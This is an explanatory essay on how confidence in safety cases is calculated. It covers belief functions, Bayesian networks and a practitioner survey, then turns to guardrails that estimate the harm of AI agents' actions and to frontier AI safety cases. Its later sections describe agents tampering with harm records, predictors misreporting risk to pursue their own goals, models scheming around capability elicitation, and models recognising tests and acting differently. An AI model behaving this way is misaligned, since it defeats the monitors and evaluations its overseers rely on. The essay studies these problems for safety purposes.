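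For the distrusted hazard list, they treat the list's completeness as a sideclaim. With the original 85% confidence in the list, confidence in safety is 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5%. It rises to 89.9% if confidence in the list is 99.9%, and falls to 0.09% if confidence in the list is 0.1%, though reviewers would already have rejected the argument in that case. The formula solves the problem even without the earlier review, because the rest of the argument can no longer compensate for a bad list.

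So the reply prevents known problems from disappearing into an average, but it leaves the hardest decisions to the people who judge whether each subclaim is true. It also changes what the number is for. NASA asked whether calculated confidence could justify putting a system into service, and Bloomfield and Rushby assign that decision mainly to logic and the search for objections. They support their method with worked examples, as the earlier researchers did. Graydon and Holloway had suggested three stronger tests:

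- Do different assessors get similar results from the same argument?
- Do different but acceptable arguments for the same system give similar results?
- Do systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents?

A method that always returned "medium" would pass the first two, so only the third can show that the numbers are meaningful. It is also the hardest to carry out, because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential.

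Hafver and colleagues use three labels, which avoids the need for a threshold between weak and strong numbers. In their example, the claim is that a program finds cracks in photographs of a structure as well as an expert who inspects the structure in person. Tests show that the program matches experts who look at the same photographs. But experts might find more cracks in person, and nobody has settled that doubt, so the top claim is "uncertain" however good the test results are. The scheme never hides a weak point, but it gives an argument with one small doubt the same label as one with twenty serious doubts.

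### A test that accepts faulty software

Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend Bayesian networks where subclaims depend on each other in complicated ways, provided the network is built for the particular argument. They consider the hazard-list example a warning against standard patterns. Their own example is a program that passes its tests, as judged by a test oracle, a procedure that decides whether each output is correct. The program and the oracle both come from the same specification, so an error in the specification can let an incorrect program pass.

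The network starts with a 99% probability that the specification is correct. The program is correct with a probability of 99% if the specification is correct and 50% if it is not. The oracle is also much more likely to be correct if the specification is. The last table gives the probability that the program passes:

| | Correct oracle | Faulty oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 100% | 50% |
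| Incorrect program | 5% | 30% |

Bloomfield and Rushby report that an incorrect program has a 33% probability of passing. When they add a check on whether the specification is clear enough to test against, and engineers begin testing only if it gets a high rating, the probability falls to 13%. Averaging the confidences in the written argument could not show this, because averaging handles the specification, the oracle and the test result separately.

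The printed tables produce different figures, 13.7% without the check and 7.6% with it. Getting the published results requires an 86% chance that an incorrect program passes with a faulty oracle, instead of the printed 30%. Someone may have entered 0.30 for "pass" and 0.05 for "fail", which the software would rescale to 0.86 and 0.14. The conclusion still holds because the check cuts the risk by nearly half, and Bloomfield and Rushby say they plucked the numbers "from the air". But the slip is the same kind of error as those in the NASA study and the hazard-list network, and all three results looked plausible enough to publish.

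### The case for belief functions

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that Dempster-Shafer theory is a plausible way to assess how well a piece of evidence supports a claim. They reject it for the steps above the evidence, where they think an argument should proceed by logic. In their view, methods based on the theory are used to judge the argument's soundness, its strength and the objections to it all at once. They also see the many rival combination rules as a sign that the theory remains unsettled.

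The first objection applies to how researchers have used the theory, not to its mathematics. An assessor could settle the objections and check the logic before calculating with masses. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015) come close to this in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*. They assume that no evidence in a finished safety case shows a claim to be false, so they give each claim a mass for confidence and one for uncertainty, but none for disbelief.

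If claims B and C independently support claim A, their formula is

confidence in A = pB + qC − pB × qC

B and C stand for the confidence in each claim, and p and q for the confidence that each claim alone would justify A. With p and q equal to 1 and confidences of 0.95 and 0.90, the result is 0.995, the same as in Bloomfield and Rushby's formula for independent checks. The dispute about rival combination rules does not apply here because there is no conflict without disbelief.

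Belief functions don't have to hide a bad hazard either. When claim A needs both B and C, Guiochet and colleagues give B and C each a weight for how much its absence would reduce confidence in A. If both weights are 1 and there is no confidence in C, there is no confidence in A.

The weights have a flaw, though. When B and C both have full support, the confidence in A is the average of their weights. If B has a weight of 1 and C is a minor matter with a weight of 0.1, confidence in A can never exceed 0.55, even though nothing is missing. Graydon and Holloway also point out that the general formula and the table for this case do not match. The calculation is still useful for finding weak points, which is its stated purpose. Guiochet and colleagues change the confidence in one element at a time from its lowest to its highest reasonable value and plot how much confidence in the top claim changes,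 so engineers can see where better evidence would help most. This only requires the ranking of the elements to be roughly right.

Belief functions have a clear advantage when an argument fails without showing that the system is dangerous. A bad hazard list, for example, only means that nobody knows whether the system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence as the probability that a claim is true. With 0.1% confidence in the hazard list, their formula gives 0.09% confidence that the system is safe, which would mean that it is almost certainly unsafe. A mass function can instead put 0.0009 on "safe", nothing on "unsafe" and the rest on "unknown", so the engineers know to look for hazards before they redesign the system.

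Other researchers have kept working on these methods since the NASA study. Hafver and colleagues mention a 2019 method by Wang and colleagues as one attempt to address the study's criticism. In 2024, Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet published a Dempster-Shafer method and acknowledged that multiplying fractions at each step can exaggerate or weaken confidence as it moves up the argument. They propose an alternative based on possibilistic logic, which reasons about how possible and how necessary a claim is.

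### What practitioners use

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on safety cases or similar arguments for real systems, in industries such as cars, aviation, defence and rail. All 19 relied on reviews by colleagues or independent experts. Twelve used defeaters and nine used checklists. Only two had applied a quantitative method to a real system.

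Thirteen of the 19 participants had a negative opinion of quantitative methods, one had a positive opinion, and the rest had none or gave unclear answers. Several doubted that the results were trustworthy, and some argued that a number without a basis in reality is worse than no number, because managers are used to trusting numbers in other areas of engineering. One participant imagined telling a regulator that confidence was 86% and then having to defend the mathematics. Ten found the results hard to interpret. Diemert and colleagues ask what a score of 0.82 would mean, and whether further work that raised it to 0.87 would justify deploying the system.

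The number of inputs is another obstacle. Idmessaoud's Dempster-Shafer method needs four numbers for each claim at the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above, by Diemert and colleagues' count. A safety case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider has about 500 elements, so an assessor would have to supply at least 1,500 numbers.

These opinions are better evidence of why people avoid the methods than of how well the methods work. Of the 13 critics, 11 had heard of quantitative methods but never used one on a real system, and another first heard of them during the interview. The only participant with a positive view was one of the two with practical experience. This person found that experts gave useful answers when they reacted to a Bayesian starting estimate, even an arbitrary one. Diemert and colleagues recruited mostly through their own professional contacts,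 so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

The interviews support Bloomfield and Rushby's decision to look for objections first. One participant's company had written safety cases for several releases of its product before it began searching them systematically for reasons for doubt. It found about 25 problems that nobody had noticed, and around 12 of them were difficult to fix. But participants also said that there is no rule for when to stop looking for defeaters. One thought that people trusted peer review too much. Nine of the 19 worried about how to tell whether any assessment of confidence, with or without numbers, was trustworthy.

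## Estimating harm from AI agents before they act

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging an AI agent's actions one at a time, whereas engineers use a safety case to judge a whole system, usually before its release. AI agents are programs that carry out a task by choosing their own steps, such as running commands or sending emails. Before each step, a separate program called a guardrail estimates the probability that the step would cause "harm", which the paper defines as violating a safety specification, and blocks the step if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Nobody knows the true probability, so the method aims for an estimate that is unlikely to be too low.

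### Plausible but pessimistic theories

A theory, in this method, gives a probability for everything the guardrail might observe and a probability of harm for every action. The guardrail starts with a prior over many theories and updates it by Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent that looks after a company's computers proposes deleting a folder of old files, and three theories remain:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm if it is true | Product |
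|---|---|---|---|
| every file has a copy elsewhere | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| some files have no copy | 0.08 | 20% | 0.016 |
| the company must keep these originals by law | 0.02 | 90% | 0.018 |

The products add up to an average risk of 3.5%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold would allow the deletion. But if the third theory is true, the deletion will probably cause harm. The first version of the method therefore selects the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's probability of harm, 90%, so the guardrail blocks the deletion.

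The second version ranks the theories from most to least probable and shortlists each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. The estimate is the highest probability of harm given by any theory on the shortlist. In the example, the estimate is 0.1% if α is 0.1, 20% if α is 0.05, and 90% if α is 0.01.

### What the theorems assume

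Bengio and colleagues prove three limits on the true probability of harm. In the table, δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails.

| Estimate | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| harm under the theory with the largest product | The theories can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, no two are identical, and the true one has a prior above zero. Observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. | After some finite number of observations, the estimate is never below the true probability. |
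| largest product, divided by δ times the true theory's prior | The theories can be numbered, and the true one has a prior above zero. Observations may depend on each other. | With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the estimate is never too low at any time. |
| highest harm on the shortlist | As in the row above, and α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior. | As in the row above. |

The first theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough, so an operator cannot tell when the guarantee begins. It also rarely applies to an agent, because an agent's actions affect what it observes next. The other two theorems allow for this, but both depend on the true theory's prior. If that prior is 10% and δ is 5%, the second formula gives the deletion a limit of 0.018 / 0.005 = 3.6, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The shortlist needs an α below 0.005, so it includes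 all three theories and gives a limit of 90%.

The developer doesn't know which theory is true, so they have to guess how small its prior might be. Suppose the prior halves with every extra bit needed to describe a theory, and the true theory takes 100 bits. For a 5% chance of failure, α must be below about 4 × 10⁻³². An α that small makes the shortlist long, and it could include theories under which almost any action is dangerous.

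None of the three guarantees holds if the true theory has a prior of zero. The paper gives the example of a fair coin when the only available theories are that it is biased towards heads or equally biased towards tails. Suppose the chance of heads is 60% under the first theory and 40% under the second. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, an ordinary result for a fair coin, the first theory is 58 times as probable as the second. After 45 heads, the ratio is reversed. With more tosses, the guardrail would swing between near-certainty in one wrong theory and in the other. Conservative Bayesian inference looks for the worst prior, whereas the guardrail uses a given prior and searches only among the theories that the prior allows.

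The shortlist helps with the difficult problem that an agent might tamper with the record of harm. One theory takes the harm variable to mean that harm occurred, while another takes it to mean that somebody recorded harm. Both predict the same observations while the recording works, so data cannot distinguish them. If α is small enough, both stay on the shortlist. The guardrail can then block the first attempt at tampering, provided the true theory counts tampering as harmful.

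### An experiment with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a "bandit", a standard problem named after slot machines. An agent chooses among ten arms up to 25 times. Each arm has a known set of features, drawn at random from ten possible ones. Each feature is worth one point or nothing, and the agent has to infer these values from rewards that also vary by chance. There are 1,024 possible theories about the values, all equally probable at the start. The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a limit, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous.

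The limit is the expected average reward of the best arm, which works out at about 4.1 points. The risks for different arms are then:

| Arm's average reward | Chance of an explosion per pull | Chance within 25 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.09% | 2% |
| 2 points | 1.7% | 35% |
| 3 points | 13% | 97% |
| 4 points | 45% | almost 100% |

Suppose the guardrail blocks any pull with an estimated risk above 10%. Before the first pull, a guardrail that averages over all the theories allows arms with up to four features. A guardrail that uses the most pessimistic theory assumes every feature is worth a point, so it allows arms with at most two features. By these figures, the pessimistic guardrail blocks all ten arms and ends the game immediately in 57% of cases, compared with 1% for the averaging guardrail. But each four-feature arm that the averaging guardrail allows has a one-in-16 chance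 of being worth four points.

The published results, from 10,000 games, show the same trade-off. With α close to 0, the shortlist guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. Reward rose with the extra risk up to a point, but with a 10% threshold and a high α, early explosions began to reduce it. At intermediate values of α, the shortlist performed much like the simple average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions at the 10% threshold, because small risks add up over 25 pulls.

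The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer a shortlist with a moderate α over an average. Such a shortlist also lacks the theorem's guarantee, because 95% assurance with 1,024 equally probable theories requires an α below 1 in 20,480. Larger values of α still overestimated the risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the less dangerous arms. When the true risk was 50%, a large α usually led to an underestimate.

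*Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (Bengio, 2024) describes its experiments as "toy settings" that allow exact calculation. For a real agent, a neural network would have to approximate the probabilities of the theories and find the pessimistic ones quickly. The paper lists both as open problems, along with the risk that the agent learns to find actions whose harm the network underestimates.

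### Guardrails since 2024

Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is developing a "Scientist AI" that would make such estimates. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using it as a guardrail for other AI systems. The guardrail can reject questions that start from a nearly impossible premise, because the probability of harm given a premise has the premise's own probability as its denominator and is undefined when that probability is zero.

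*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different danger, that the predictor itself develops goals and misreports risks to achieve them. The paper proposes training the predictor on text that separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and never rewarding it for the consequences of its answers. It proves that, under its assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates, which are rare among possible predictors and which the training does not encourage.

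This guarantee is weaker than the 2024 one in an important respect, because it measures harm by the predictor's ideal Bayesian estimate rather than the truth. An honest predictor may rate a toxic chemical as safe if the training data contain no sign of its toxicity, and the theorem still holds. The paper excludes such honest mistakes from its scope.

The 2026 guardrail also measures risk differently, by comparing the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent. It withholds the answer if the natural logarithm of their ratio exceeds a threshold. Raising the risk from 1% to 2% gives a value of 0.70, while raising it from 40% to 50% gives 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would block the first answer but release the second, even though the second adds ten times as much risk. A separate limit on the total risk would prevent that release.

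The Scientist AI is still in development. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) makes the argument formally from assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. According to LawZero (2026), Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to the work in September 2026.

Researchers have already tested simpler guardrails. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot that turns on the stove and then leaves the kitchen for another task. Its monitor reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, and counts how often the agent moved from one situation to another in recorded runs. For example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on next in 31 of 184 cases, a probability of 16.8%. The monitor also assigns a small probability to possible moves that never occurred in the recordings.

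The monitor uses these counts to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold. Suppose a robot away from a lit stove has, at each step, a 70% chance of returning, a 25% chance of staying away and a 5% chance of breaking the safety rule. Its chance of breaking the rule before it returns is 0.05 / 0.75, or 6.7%, which is higher than the 5% risk in the next step alone.

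In the household tests, asking the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks. Stopping the agent under a stricter setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. In simulated driving, the monitor warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead at a threshold that caused no false alarms. These results are more practical than the bandit results, but ProbGuard uses a single learned model, whereas Bengio's method compares many theories. If an update changes how the agent behaves, the old counts may no longer apply.

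*OSGuard* (2026) tests guardrails for agents that operate a computer. The guardrails use a language model to label each proposed action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. When a guardrail blocks an action, it explains why, and the agent proposes another. The explanation can help the agent finish a useful task, but it could also help a badly behaved agent find an action that passes.

### Confidence in a cyber safety case

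Developers still need an argument for releasing the model. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's framework, to the claim that releasing a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose ones. The argument has two branches. The first uses tests to show that the model would not significantly help attackers use known methods. The second covers unknown methods, which nobody can test for, and relies on detecting new attacks and taking the model offline within seven days.

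Barrett and colleagues calculated confidence only for the seven-day claim. Their illustrative inputs gave a very low figure, and reaching 95% would require 99.3% confidence in each of the seven inputs. By the same multiplication, an argument with 70 inputs would need 99.93% for each. They doubt that anyone could justify that much confidence in claims about the future, for example that executives would shut down a profitable model within a day. They agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the numbers are more useful for comparing versions of an argument than as absolute measures.

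They also recommend measuring how much a piece of evidence changes confidence. One such measure subtracts the confidence before the evidence from the confidence after it. If a developer was already 90% confident that a model was harmless and is 92% confident after testing, the tests added only two percentage points, and most of the confidence came from the prior.

To get probabilities for individual doubts, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Language models took the place of the experts:

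1. Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each received one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst.
2. Each copy estimated a probability, and the next round's prompt included the earlier answers.
3. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds.
4. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers changed little between rounds.

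On 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the panel was better calibrated than the forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The researchers then used the panel to estimate how likely each of eight doubts about the cyber argument was to be true. It put the chance that serious attacks stay undisclosed at 69%, and the chance that developers have an incentive to avoid shutdowns at 67%. It gave the lowest probability, 19%, to models scheming to get around the extra training used to reveal their abilities.

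Seven of the eight estimates lie between 62% and 73%. Repeated runs of the same question had standard deviations of 4 to 7 points, so the panel barely distinguished these seven doubts from one another. Barrett and colleagues value the method's reproducibility, but copies of one model can make the same mistake every time. If the errors of any two copies had a correlation of 0.8, averaging the estimates of 50 copies would reduce the typical error by only about 10%. The weighting also favours a copy that ignores the others' arguments over one that learns from them.

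### Updating the argument after release

In 2024 Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed updating safety cases for frontier AI after release using safety performance indicators (SPIs), as engineers have proposed for vehicles. For the claim that monitoring detects every new kind of attack within a day, an SPI could count the attacks that took longer to detect. A single late detection would disprove the claim, but the count would omit undisclosed attacks. If 70% of late detections stay secret, there is a 34% chance that the SPI would still be zero after three of them.

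Developers have been slow to adopt even ordinary safety cases. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) reports that no frontier AI company had published one as of January 2025, although the UK's AI Safety Institute was working on them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The reviewers welcome this but ask what would make an update necessary. A safety performance indicator (SPI) would set that threshold in advance. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, developers would first have to agree on which sources of live data to trust.

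### How general-purpose AI differs from vehicles

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the standard definition of a safety case, which concerns a given application in a given operating environment. The valet-parking engineers could describe their operating environment with grades of rain, fog, light and speed. A general-purpose model has no comparable list, because its users can ask for almost anything and connect it to other software. Barrett and colleagues suggest a separate category, "contextual doubt", for outside changes that the developer cannot control. They also point out a circular problem with new attacks. The safety case relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee these attacks, but judging whether the monitoring is good enough requires estimating the harm the attacks could do.

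Test results for AI models are less independent than they look, like consecutive video frames of the same traffic cones. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests that a developer wrote by varying 20 basic requests. If the model handles every variation of a request in the same way, the 1,000 passes count as only 20 independent tests. With a uniform prior, the estimated chance of failure on a new kind of request is then 1 in 22, not 1 in 1,002. Attackers, unlike rain, can also choose inputs that target a system's weaknesses. Even if a harmful request has a one-in-a-million chance of success on each independent attempt, an attacker who automates a million attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

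Unlike a car's brakes, an AI model may recognise when it is being tested. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues cites evidence that AI systems can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour. Research listed by LawZero found that language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could tell which sentence researchers had disturbed by switching off parts of the network's internal activity or adding noise to them. Developers have used switching off in training and sometimes add noise in operation, so these disturbances might also help a model tell training from operation.

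If a model may recognise that it is being tested, a good result is weaker evidence of safety, as it is when a monitor may be broken. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, a safe model always passes, and a dangerous one passes 5% of the time when it does not recognise the tests. If the model cannot recognise the tests, passing them reduces the probability of danger to 0.6%. If a dangerous model has an 80% chance of recognising the whole set, and always passes when it does, it passes 81% of the time overall and the probability falls only to 8.3%. Adding more tests of the same kind could not bring it below 8.2%. Unannounced checks during real use could reduce it further, provided that the model cannot recognise those as well.
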